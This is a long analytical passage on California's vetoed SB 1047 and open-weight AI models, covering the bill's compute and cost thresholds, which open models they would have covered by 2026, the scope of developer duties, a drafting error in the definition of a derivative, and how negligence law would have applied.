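Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to have duties under the bill, so its view is useful evidence of whether a developer could comply. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if amended. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It now thought the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, though it was "not certain". It also wrote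 that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

Unlike Meta, Anthropic kept its weights private. Its letter did not mention open weights. Anthropic's remaining concerns included the rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It listed as a benefit that companies building foundation models might share responsibility for "foreseeable downstream risks", which a publisher of weights might well have listed as a drawback. The letter is good evidence that a closed developer could have complied, but it provides little evidence about whether an open one could have.

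Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047 a year later. It endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

### Denying the effect and defending it

At Y Combinator in late July, Wiener told a sceptical audience: "My goal is not to shut down open source." A law can have effects that its author does not want, but in his letters Wiener also denied that the bill would have this effect, with qualifications. In a heading in the May letter, he described open source as "largely protected", and he promised to protect the ability to publish models "in the vast majority of cases". He told Frazier that open models could cause harm like any others, so he would not exempt them. These statements left open the possibility that the bill would at some point stop an open model.

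Mowshowitz rejected the claim that the shutdown duty banned open source, and said that people who made it were either misinformed or lying. But he accepted that the bill might stop a company from publishing a frontier model's weights if it could not do so with reasonable care. He argued that the company should then solve the problem or keep the weights to itself, though he accepted that withholding them would deny startups and academics a model they might have used. If the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, he argued, this would be "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

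Suppose Meta had trained a covered model, and its testers had found that a cheaply retrained copy could give precise instructions for attacking the power grid. Suppose Meta had also looked for a safeguard that would survive release and found none. Wiener, Mowshowitz and LeCun could all have agreed that Meta would not publish the weights. Wiener could have called this one of the rare exceptions to his promise, Mowshowitz would have said the bill was working as it should, and LeCun could have said this was what he had warned about.

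Mowshowitz thus conceded one of the critics' points, that some of the most capable open models might never appear, but he rejected their view that this would be a loss worth preventing. Lee thought his reasoning made sense for existential risks but was more doubtful about "garden-variety" ones, since a cyberattack could do $500 million of damage without threatening civilisation. Mowshowitz would presumably answer that reasonable care already includes weighing the benefits of a release, so a model that did far more good than harm could still be published.

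Mowshowitz's concession covered only releases that fail the test of reasonable care. Lee and Ng also expected companies to withhold models that would have passed it, because nobody could be sure in advance what a jury would decide. Mowshowitz's argument does not justify losing those models, since a company might withhold a harmless model only because its lawyers feared liability.

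## Which open models the thresholds would have covered

Wiener was right that SB 1047 covered no open model in 2024, but developers also had to consider the models they would train next. Section 22602(e) of the enrolled text set two thresholds for coverage, one for the amount of computation used in training and one for the cost of renting the computing power to do it. Open-weight models have become far more capable since 2024, but published figures do not show that any released by late 2026 had passed both thresholds.

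### The two tests and who could change them

A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so one that passed only one of the two tests was exempt.

The California Legislature also specified how to calculate the cost of training. When training began, the developer would have had to reasonably estimate the cost of renting the computing power from cloud providers at typical market rates. The company's actual spending would not have mattered, so a firm that owned its chips could not have avoided coverage by pointing to low running costs. A model covered when training began would have stayed covered even if rental prices later fell.

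The definition of a covered model counted the computing power used to train the model and did not mention salaries, data or failed experiments. Most of what developers spend on computing power for research and development goes to work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A company could therefore spend several hundred million dollars on research without ever producing a covered model. The text was less clear about whether computing power used to generate synthetic training data with another model counted. Reinforcement learning after the main training run probably did count, because it adjusts the model's weights.

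From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation and updated it every year, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which the Legislature kept in the definition for 2027 onwards and linked to California consumer prices from 2026. The law firm Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) explains this, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says the agency "cannot change the monetary thresholds".

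Regulators therefore could not have lowered the dollar floor to cover small developers, as is often claimed. Only the Legislature could have done that, by passing another bill. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but this would not have extended the law to models below the dollar floor. If the computing power to train a model would cost $80 million to rent, the model would have stayed exempt even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a thousandth of its original level. By raising that threshold, however, the agency could have exempted models that cost billions.

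Mozilla complained that nothing required the thresholds to change as AI proved safe. The enrolled text partly addressed this by requiring the annual update to ensure that the definition applied to models that "pose significant risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, and by requiring the agency to consider input from the open-source community. If experience had shown that models trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations were harmless, developers would have had a good argument for a higher threshold.

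### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly. Meta reported that the model had 405 billion weights and that it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, or 38% of the threshold. The model was exempt on this ground alone, whatever it cost.

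The margin was not large by the standards of the time. If Meta had doubled both the number of weights and the amount of data for its next model, the training compute would have quadrupled to about 1.5 × 10^26. It was reasonable for critics to expect the bill to cover the next generation of Llama.

### What 10^26 operations cost

To turn operations into dollars, one needs a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and the hourly rent:

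$$\text{cost} = \frac{10^{26}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{hourly price}$$

In 2024 the standard chip for large training runs was Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour costs $2.50, the total is $176 million.

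The hourly price is the least certain of these figures because it varies with the provider and the length of the contract. But on these assumptions, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.42 an hour, which was low for an H100 in 2024. A developer who crossed the compute threshold that year would normally have crossed the cost threshold already, so the compute threshold would have determined whether the bill applied.

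Newer hardware weakens that result. Nvidia's B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. Developers can also do much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed of either chip. The bill counted every operation the same regardless of precision, so a developer who switched to 8-bit training could perform the same number of operations for about half the money.

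| Chip and precision | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million | Assumed hourly price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $1.42 | $2.50 | $176 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.85 | $2.50 | $88 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 | $4.00 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 | $4.00 | $62 million |

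All four rows assume 40% utilisation. Real runs mix the two precisions and often use the chips less efficiently at 8 bits, so their costs would fall between the rows for each chip. With mostly 8-bit training on B200s at $4 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar floor determines coverage. If rental prices rose steeply, the compute threshold would determine it instead.

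Inflation would also have raised the dollar threshold slightly, to about $103 million in 2026 if prices had risen by 3%. Over time, cheaper computation and the rising dollar threshold would have let developers train larger models that the bill didn't cover. In 2024, $100 million bought only about 5.7 × 10^25 operations under the H100 assumptions.

### Open models since the veto

Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, less than five months after the veto. xAI kept the model's weights private at launch. Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

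The leading open models used much less computing power, partly because most are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights to process each token. The rule of thumb therefore has to count only these active weights. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, and that its main training used 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirteenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many weights.

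| Open-weight model | Released | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Calculated from Meta's disclosures |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | Calculated from Kimi Team |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | Epoch AI, rated likely |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% | Epoch AI, rated confident |
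| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | Epoch AI, rated likely |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | Epoch AI, rated likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% | Epoch AI, rated likely |

Some of these figures are estimates, because developers do not always publish the information needed for the calculation. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026), for example, lists the amount of training data for Grok-1, xAI's first open model, as undisclosed. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has sometimes worked backwards from a model's benchmark scores, a method that can mislead if a developer trains unusually efficiently. However, the figures are far enough from the threshold that even considerable errors would not change which models it covered. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to be too low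 by a factor of ten for the model to reach the threshold.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also shows how much the dollar floor limited the agency. On the H100 assumptions above, renting the compute to train it would cost about $17 million, well below the floor. In 2027 the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to any level and still not have covered a model like it.

Kimi K3 is the hardest released model to place. Moonshot AI launched it in July 2026, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the weights by 27 July. The newsletter genaiassembling reported their arrival that month in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot AI says the model has 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion active, but neither its model card nor the newsletter's account of the technical report gives the total training compute. To reach 10^26 operations in its main training run, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion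 tokens, ten times as many as Kimi K2. If Moonshot used 50 trillion, the run took about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and later reinforcement learning would have needed more than twice that amount to push the total over the threshold. K3 was probably below it, but this is inferred from the model's size, not disclosed.

Two large American releases are similarly uncertain cases. A Hugging Face survey of open models, described in Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 561 billion weights and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, at 952 billion. If a tenth of each model's weights were active, Nemotron would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold and Inkling about 175 trillion. Both amounts are implausibly large compared with the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2, though a larger active share would lower them.

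Developers had not released the weights of any model that clearly or possibly exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, though it rates that estimate as speculative, and lists the model as available only through an API. It also lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as API-only and gives no compute figure for it. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max, which was still well below the threshold at an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Meta previewed an open-weight model called Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but did not release it with the smaller Llama 4 models. Its announced 288 billion active weights and at least 30 trillion training tokens imply about 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

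Grok 3 is the most important model whose weights have been promised but apparently not released. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether this would still happen. The weights do not appear to have been released by early December. If xAI does release them, Grok 3 could be the first open-weight model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, since 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision would have cost well over $100 million at 2024 prices.

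The record may still be missing a model. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said that "a major US lab returned to open weights" over the summer, but its introduction did not name the lab. A very large release from an American company with that much computing power would be the most likely exception.

Open models were still not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Mozilla reported that on another index, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Developers of open models made up for smaller training runs with better methods. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot's data showed that K3 turned computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2.

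LeCun and Lofgren warned that the bill would end open-source AI or the release of open models, but it would have imposed no duties for many of the open models that competed with the frontier in 2025 and 2026. Lee had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that efficiency gains might keep training costs below $100 million. The critics' prediction could still be right about the largest American models. But SB 1047 never became law, so it cannot explain why Grok 3 and Muse Spark stayed closed.

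### Whether a base model counted

Howard had argued that a base model did not meet the June text's definition of an AI model, because it only predicts missing words. If that were also true of the enrolled text, a developer could have published the base model from any training run, however large, as long as it left the fine-tuning to others.

The enrolled text applies the old definition to "artificial intelligence" and leaves "artificial intelligence model" undefined. Howard could still say that a file of weights influences nothing until someone puts it into a product. But the definition requires only outputs that "can influence" an environment, and a base model's output can influence a computer as soon as someone connects the two.

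The surrounding definitions are harder to reconcile with his reading because together they describe a base model and what people do to it afterwards. The bill treats a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative of that model, which makes sense only if the model exists before anyone builds a system around it. The developer is whoever performs the "initial training", and "fine-tuning" and "post-training modification" both refer to later changes.

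Howard's reading would also have left the act with almost nothing to regulate, because a conventional training run spends nearly all of its computing power on the base model. Courts try to avoid readings that defeat a statute, and the act required them to construe its terms liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A developer who relied on Howard's exception would probably have lost in court. Covered base models would therefore have needed the same safety work as finished assistants, the outcome in Howard's dilemma that troubled open developers most.

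### Developers outside California

The thresholds did not vary by location, and the bill did not require developers to be in California. "Developer" meant any person who performed the initial training, and "person" included any company or other nongovernmental organisation. A government-run laboratory might therefore have fallen outside the bill. The law firm Foley read the July version as covering companies that trained or provided covered models in California.

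That is a sensible limit, because California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct wholly outside the state. Conduct that reaches Californian customers is different. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. On the same principle, a company that offered a model to Californians could expect the bill to apply even if it trained the model in Tennessee. A developer who only posted weights on a site abroad would have had a better argument that a Californian court lacked jurisdiction.

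The bill's definition of "person" did not exclude Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but enforcing the bill against them would have been difficult. The Attorney General could have sued a company that sold services to Californians and might have collected from its American assets. If the company had no American assets, California would have needed a Chinese court to enforce the penalty, which would be unlikely. None of these companies' open models in the table came close to the compute threshold anyway.

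If a Chinese company had published a covered model and ignored the law, Californians could still have used it. The bill required the company that trained a covered model to test and safeguard it, but did not forbid anyone to download the weights. A Californian startup would have taken on those duties only by retraining a covered model on a very large scale. So even if the bill had stopped American companies from publishing covered models, startups and researchers would have kept access to foreign ones. Many already depend on foreign models. The Hugging Face survey reported by Wallstreetcn found that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models.

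## What the bill required for copies outside the developer's control

Once a model passed both thresholds, its developer had to meet the duties in section 22603 of the enrolled text. Some of these duties applied only to copies "controlled by the developer", while others applied to all copies, whoever held them. Wiener usually answered critics by pointing to the full shutdown duty, which covered only copies the developer controlled. Brooks built his case on the duties that covered all copies, so the two could disagree while both quoting the bill accurately.

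### Which duties carried the limit

| Duty of the developer | Clause of section 22603 | Limited to copies the developer controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | (a)(1) | Yes |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | (a)(2) | Yes, through the definition in section 22602(k) |
| Put senior staff in charge of compliance | (a)(4) | Yes |
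| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | (g) | Yes |
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | (a)(3) | No |
| Take other appropriate measures to keep derivatives from posing such a risk | (a)(8) | No |
| Put appropriate safeguards in place | (b)(3) | No |
| Make the actions of derivatives traceable to them | (b)(4) | No, but only "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains | (c) | No |

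A developer had to file an annual statement of compliance only while the model, or derivatives under the developer's control, remained in use or available. But the statement had to assess the harm that any derivative might reasonably cause, including those the developer did not control.

A developer did not have to report what other people did with downloaded copies. However, the bill's definition of a safety incident included a "critical failure" of controls that limit people's ability to modify a covered model. If someone published a cheap way to defeat protections built into the weights, the developer might have had to report that failure, because it affected the original model as well as the copies.

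The California Legislature included the limit in some paragraphs of subdivision (a) but not in others nearby. Courts normally presume that such a difference is deliberate. A developer who argued that the safeguards duty implicitly included the same limit would have had to explain why the Legislature stated it elsewhere.

The bill's wording was broad partly to close a loophole. Early drafts exempted "derivative models" from most duties, and an exact copy counted as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) pointed out that a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. In June the committee closed the loophole by applying the duties to both covered models and their derivatives.

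That fix was aimed at developers' own copies, but earlier text had already covered misuse by other people. The California Legislature's text of 8 April required safeguards to stop anyone from using a derivative model to cause a critical harm. It also required developers to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built derivatives. The enrolled text does not include the second requirement, so a publisher of weights would not have had to police its users through a licence.

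The duties that were not limited to copies under the developer's control still did not require it to do anything to a copy that someone else held. The duties in subdivision (a) began before training, and those in (b) applied before release. Subdivision (c) restricted the developer's decision to use or publish a model. After release, the developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, but it could act on the result only by improving its next version or taking down its download page.

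An open developer therefore had to predict, before publishing the weights, what strangers would do with them, and to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. It did not have to supervise those strangers. The words "controlled by the developer" don't address the duty to predict and withhold, which is the fourth step in the critics' argument.

### How the shutdown duty shrank

The 8 April text defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This could be any person, so the definition included a copy on a student's laptop. A developer had to be able to shut down every copy in the world unless it determined that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, even after modification. The critics who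 called this duty impossible in the spring were right about models for which the developer could not make that determination.

On 5 June the California Legislature narrowed the definition to computers held by the original developer or by "a person that operates a computing cluster". The definition therefore still covered a startup running a downloaded copy in a large rented data centre, unless a new exception applied. The exception covered models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. Developers usually publish weights under this kind of standard licence, which anyone can accept. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that these exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

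The committee redefined full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model rather than into the model itself. The committee also abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so every covered model now needed a shutdown capability. This made the limit to the developer's own copies more important.

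The middle part of the new definition lacked that limit. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz argued that the duty therefore applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". Defenders could make a good case that a downloaded copy fell under the last part, which did have the limit, because the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. But in ordinary English a copy of a covered model is also a covered model, so the firm's reading was reasonable. The August amendments settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the middle part.

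The enrolled text does not define "control". Developers often publish weights under licences that end if the user breaks the terms, and an Attorney General might have argued that the right to end a licence is a form of control. That argument would probably have failed, because ending a licence does not stop a computer from running the model. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also explains that a developer does not control copies of published weights that other people use.

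Andreessen Horowitz also objected that developers would have to build a kill switch into a model before training it, and that hackers could exploit the switch. The enrolled text still required developers to have the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. But they could meet that requirement by being able to stop their own machines, and the published weights did not have to include a shutdown mechanism.

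Section 22604 provided for a weaker kind of shutdown that could reach some users of open models. It applied to companies that rent out very large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to "train or operate models". A company running an open model at that scale could in principle have lost access to its rented machines. The section did not specify when an operator had to shut a customer down, and it did not affect anyone who ran a model on their own hardware or rented less computing power.

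### Tracing harm back to a model

The attribution duty was the least familiar of the unlimited duties. A developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could accurately and reliably attribute the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, "to them", meaning the models. If a model planned a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, investigators were supposed to be able to tell which model it was.

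Brooks's comparison with a paper company that must monitor its customers' writing fits the April text better than the enrolled one. The April text required the developer to make harm traceable both to the model and to "any user responsible for those actions". For an open model, that would have meant knowing who had downloaded it and what they were doing. The enrolled text dropped the reference to users. It was closer to requiring the paper company to use a watermark, so that the paper in a ransom note could be traced to its maker.

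A developer can try to build such a mark into a model's output or its weights. Someone who fine-tunes the model may be able to weaken or remove it, as with other safeguards. But the duty required only reasonable care, and only what was reasonably possible. Mowshowitz contrasted it with AB 3211, a contemporary Californian bill that called for 99% reliable watermarks. A developer who used the best available method and disclosed its weaknesses would have had a good defence, so this duty alone would not have prevented an open release.

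The other unlimited duties were stricter. The safeguards clause required reasonable care but lacked the phrase about what was reasonably possible. Subdivision (c) did not mention care, so a developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained, however hard it had tried to remove that risk.

### Who was a developer and what was a derivative

Section 22602(i) defined a developer as a person who trained a new model above both thresholds or fine-tuned an existing covered model, or a derivative of one, on a large enough scale.

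Earlier drafts defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, and then excluded groups such as end users and application makers. The committee thought the exclusions created loopholes, so it tied the definition to training. Under the enrolled text, a hospital that ran a downloaded model, a startup that built a product on one and a website that hosted the file were not developers, because none of them had trained the model.

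"Covered model derivative" classified copies of models and not people. Section 22602(f) listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy modified in some way other than fine-tuning, for instance by giving it tools;
- a fine-tuned copy, within limits on computing power and cost;
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill placed its duties on developers, and a person who made a small modification to a model was not a developer, even though the modified copy was a derivative. Andreessen Horowitz conflated these two definitions. Because the July text set no minimum size or cost for most derivatives, the firm concluded that anyone who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". If a startup changed a few settings in a downloaded model, the original developer might have been responsible for the result, but the startup would have had no duties under section 22603.

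The firm was also right that under the July text, fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations produced a new covered model regardless of cost. That much computation would have cost about $53 million at 2024 prices for H100 chips, too much for most startups, but falling prices would have made it affordable.

The August amendments added the $10 million minimum. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who spent less than this on fine-tuning would not be a developer and would have "no obligations". He also wrote that only a person's own fine-tuning would count towards the threshold, because people who download an open model often do not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Several companies could therefore each have done a moderate amount of fine-tuning on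 the same model without any of them becoming its developer. Calvin thought that existing legal principles would stop companies from deliberately splitting up a project to avoid the bill.

### The $10 million clause

The August amendments also appear to have introduced a drafting error in the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Under clause (f)(3), a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause left out the cheap fine-tunes that worried critics most.

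The version the committee proposed in June had only the first condition, so every fine-tune below the compute threshold was a derivative. The law firm Foley (2024) described the definition the same way in July. The California Legislature's comparison of versions shows that the bill included the $10 million condition by 22 August.

The Legislature probably copied this wording from the definition of a covered model, which uses almost the same words. Under that definition, a fine-tuner becomes a developer only by exceeding both the compute threshold and $10 million, so the second condition protects people with small budgets. In the definition of a derivative, the same condition excludes fine-tunes that cost too little. To keep the original developer responsible for small fine-tunes, the Legislature needed to include copies that fell below either threshold. Other details also suggest haste. The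 $10 million figure rises with inflation in one definition but not in the other, and a fine-tune of exactly 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million fits both definitions.

Most people who explained the bill ignored the literal wording. The sponsors' summary defines a derivative simply as a copy or "modified version" of a covered model, and Mowshowitz likewise treated cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) came closer to the literal reading, reporting that models fine-tuned for less than $10 million were exempt from the bill's requirements, but it may only have been loosely describing the exemption for the people who fine-tuned them.

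Lawyers who wrote about the bill in two accounts did not address the problem. Calvin explained what the $10 million minimum meant for fine-tuners but did not mention its effect on the definition of a derivative. Lawyers at Covington included the $10 million condition in that definition on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, but did not comment on the result. They also reversed the compute condition, stating that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to choose between the readings.

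A developer relying on the literal reading would have had a respectable argument. The words are clear and appear twice, once for the period before 2027 and once for the period after. The definition begins with "means", which normally makes a list complete. Courts would have had to construe the act liberally, but that would only have helped them choose between possible meanings, not allowed them to rewrite a definition. A developer facing a large penalty could also have argued that it was entitled to rely on the text as written.

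The literal reading has strange results, however. A copy given access to a search engine would have counted as a derivative even if the change cost nothing, but a copy retrained for $5,000 to help with weapons would not have. The original developer would have been responsible for a $15 million project by another large company, but not for retraining that a stranger did in an afternoon.

Cheaper computing would also have left the clause without effect. With 8-bit training on Nvidia's B200 chips, at 40% of their peak speed, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 4.6 million chip-hours. At less than $2.16 per chip-hour, this would cost less than $10 million, so no fine-tune could meet both conditions. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall that far by January 2027. Courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

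The bill required developers to account for post-training modifications in their tests, and section 22602(n) set no minimum cost for these, so cheap ones counted. It would be odd to require developers to test for cheap fine-tuning and then let them ignore the results.

California courts sometimes correct drafting errors. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in the legal test for insanity because it did not believe voters had intended the literal meaning. The error in SB 1047 would have needed a larger correction, since a court would have had to reverse the cost condition as well as change how it was joined to the compute condition.

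A court might have avoided the question, because the safeguards clause covered harm that the covered model itself "materially enabled" as well as harm from derivatives. If an attacker downloaded a covered model, retrained it for $5,000 and used it to shut down a power grid, the original model had arguably enabled the attack, whether or not the retrained copy counted as a derivative. Calvin applied the same test to models that bad actors had modified, and he did not suggest that the cost of the modification mattered.

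The usual reading was therefore the more likely one, and even if a court had rejected it, the original developer might still have been responsible. A cautious company could not have published weights assuming that someone else would be responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The drafting error therefore does little to help the bill's defenders answer its critics.

### One release, four copies

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost well above $100 million, and publishes the weights. Four people download them.

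| What the person does | Status of the resulting copy | Does the person become a developer? | Did the original developer's safeguards duty extend to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | Derivative | No | Yes |
| Spends $5,000 on fine-tuning | Derivative on the usual reading; neither a derivative nor a covered model on the literal one | No | Yes on the usual reading; otherwise only if the original model materially enabled the harm |
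| Spends $15 million on fine-tuning, using less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | No | Yes |
| Spends $15 million on fine-tuning, using more than 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Yes | Not as a derivative |

If a hospital ran an unmodified copy of the model and a thief stole it from the hospital's server, the bill would not have required the developer to report the theft, to have secured the server, or to be able to shut down the copy. But before publishing the model, the developer would have had to consider what someone like the thief could do with it.

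Whoever makes the $5,000 fine-tune has no duties under the bill, though other laws still forbid using it to commit a crime. The company probably never learns that the copy exists. The company's legal position depends on whether it tested the effects of cheap retraining before release, what the tests showed, and whether publishing the model was reasonable given the results.

A fine-tuner who spent $15 million but stayed below the compute threshold would also have had no duties. Ghaffary (2024) reported Wiener's assurance that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. That summary was slightly too broad, because a fine-tuner also had to meet the compute threshold. In 2024, $15 million would have bought about 8.5 × 10^24 operations on H100 chips at $2.50 an hour, less than a third of that threshold. The company that published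 the weights would have remained responsible for a version that a well-funded business had spent months changing.

To cross the compute threshold for $15 million, a fine-tuner would have needed to run B200s, a newer chip, at 8-bit precision for less than $3.24 an hour. It would then have had to meet every duty in section 22603 for the new model, including those that applied before training began. If it published the new model's weights, it would have faced the same problem as the original company with copies held by others.

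Wiener told Piper that the original developer was no longer liable at that point. The bill's text mostly supports him, since the new model was not a derivative of the old one. But the original company's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. So the company had to consider even the largest fine-tunes in its pre-release testing, although the fine-tuner would be responsible for testing and safeguarding the result.

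## What reasonable care would have required of a developer who publishes weights

Before publishing a covered model, a developer would have had to take "reasonable care" over its safeguards, and could not have published it if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The enrolled text defined neither phrase. Courts would have interpreted both using negligence law, where judges have used them for generations.

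### Duty, breach and causation

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused harm.

The duty of reasonable care is broad and does not depend on a contract. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a want of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing in April. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, puts the duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. An article on the legal site Lawfare explains that a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that an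 AI developer can breach it by carelessly developing, storing or releasing a system. A developer could therefore owe a duty to people living near a sabotaged chemical plant, even if they had never used an AI model.

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. The best-known test comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in the harbour with nobody aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

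$$B < P \times L$$

For example, a $100 repair that removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 accident is worth making, because the expected loss it prevents is $500. If the repair only reduces that chance, P is the size of the reduction.

Hand had reasoned similarly in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather warnings. A radio cost little compared with the cargo, and although most tugs lacked one at the time, the court held the owner responsible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show that American courts ask whether a practice is reasonable, and that a common practice can still be unreasonable.

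Under the standard instruction, California jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. They do not usually see Hand's formula, but it is useful for identifying which facts their answer depends on.

To decide causation, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

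### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a covered model and will sell access to it through its own servers in any case. It is deciding whether to publish the weights as well, so the precaution to consider is keeping them private. All of these figures are hypothetical:

- B is $400 million. By keeping the weights private, the company would give up $50 million in goodwill and free improvements from outside programmers. Other people would give up $350 million in cheaper products, research and better defences against hackers.
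- L is $20 billion, the damage from a major cyberattack on the power grid.
- P is the extra chance of such an attack if the weights are public. It leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway.

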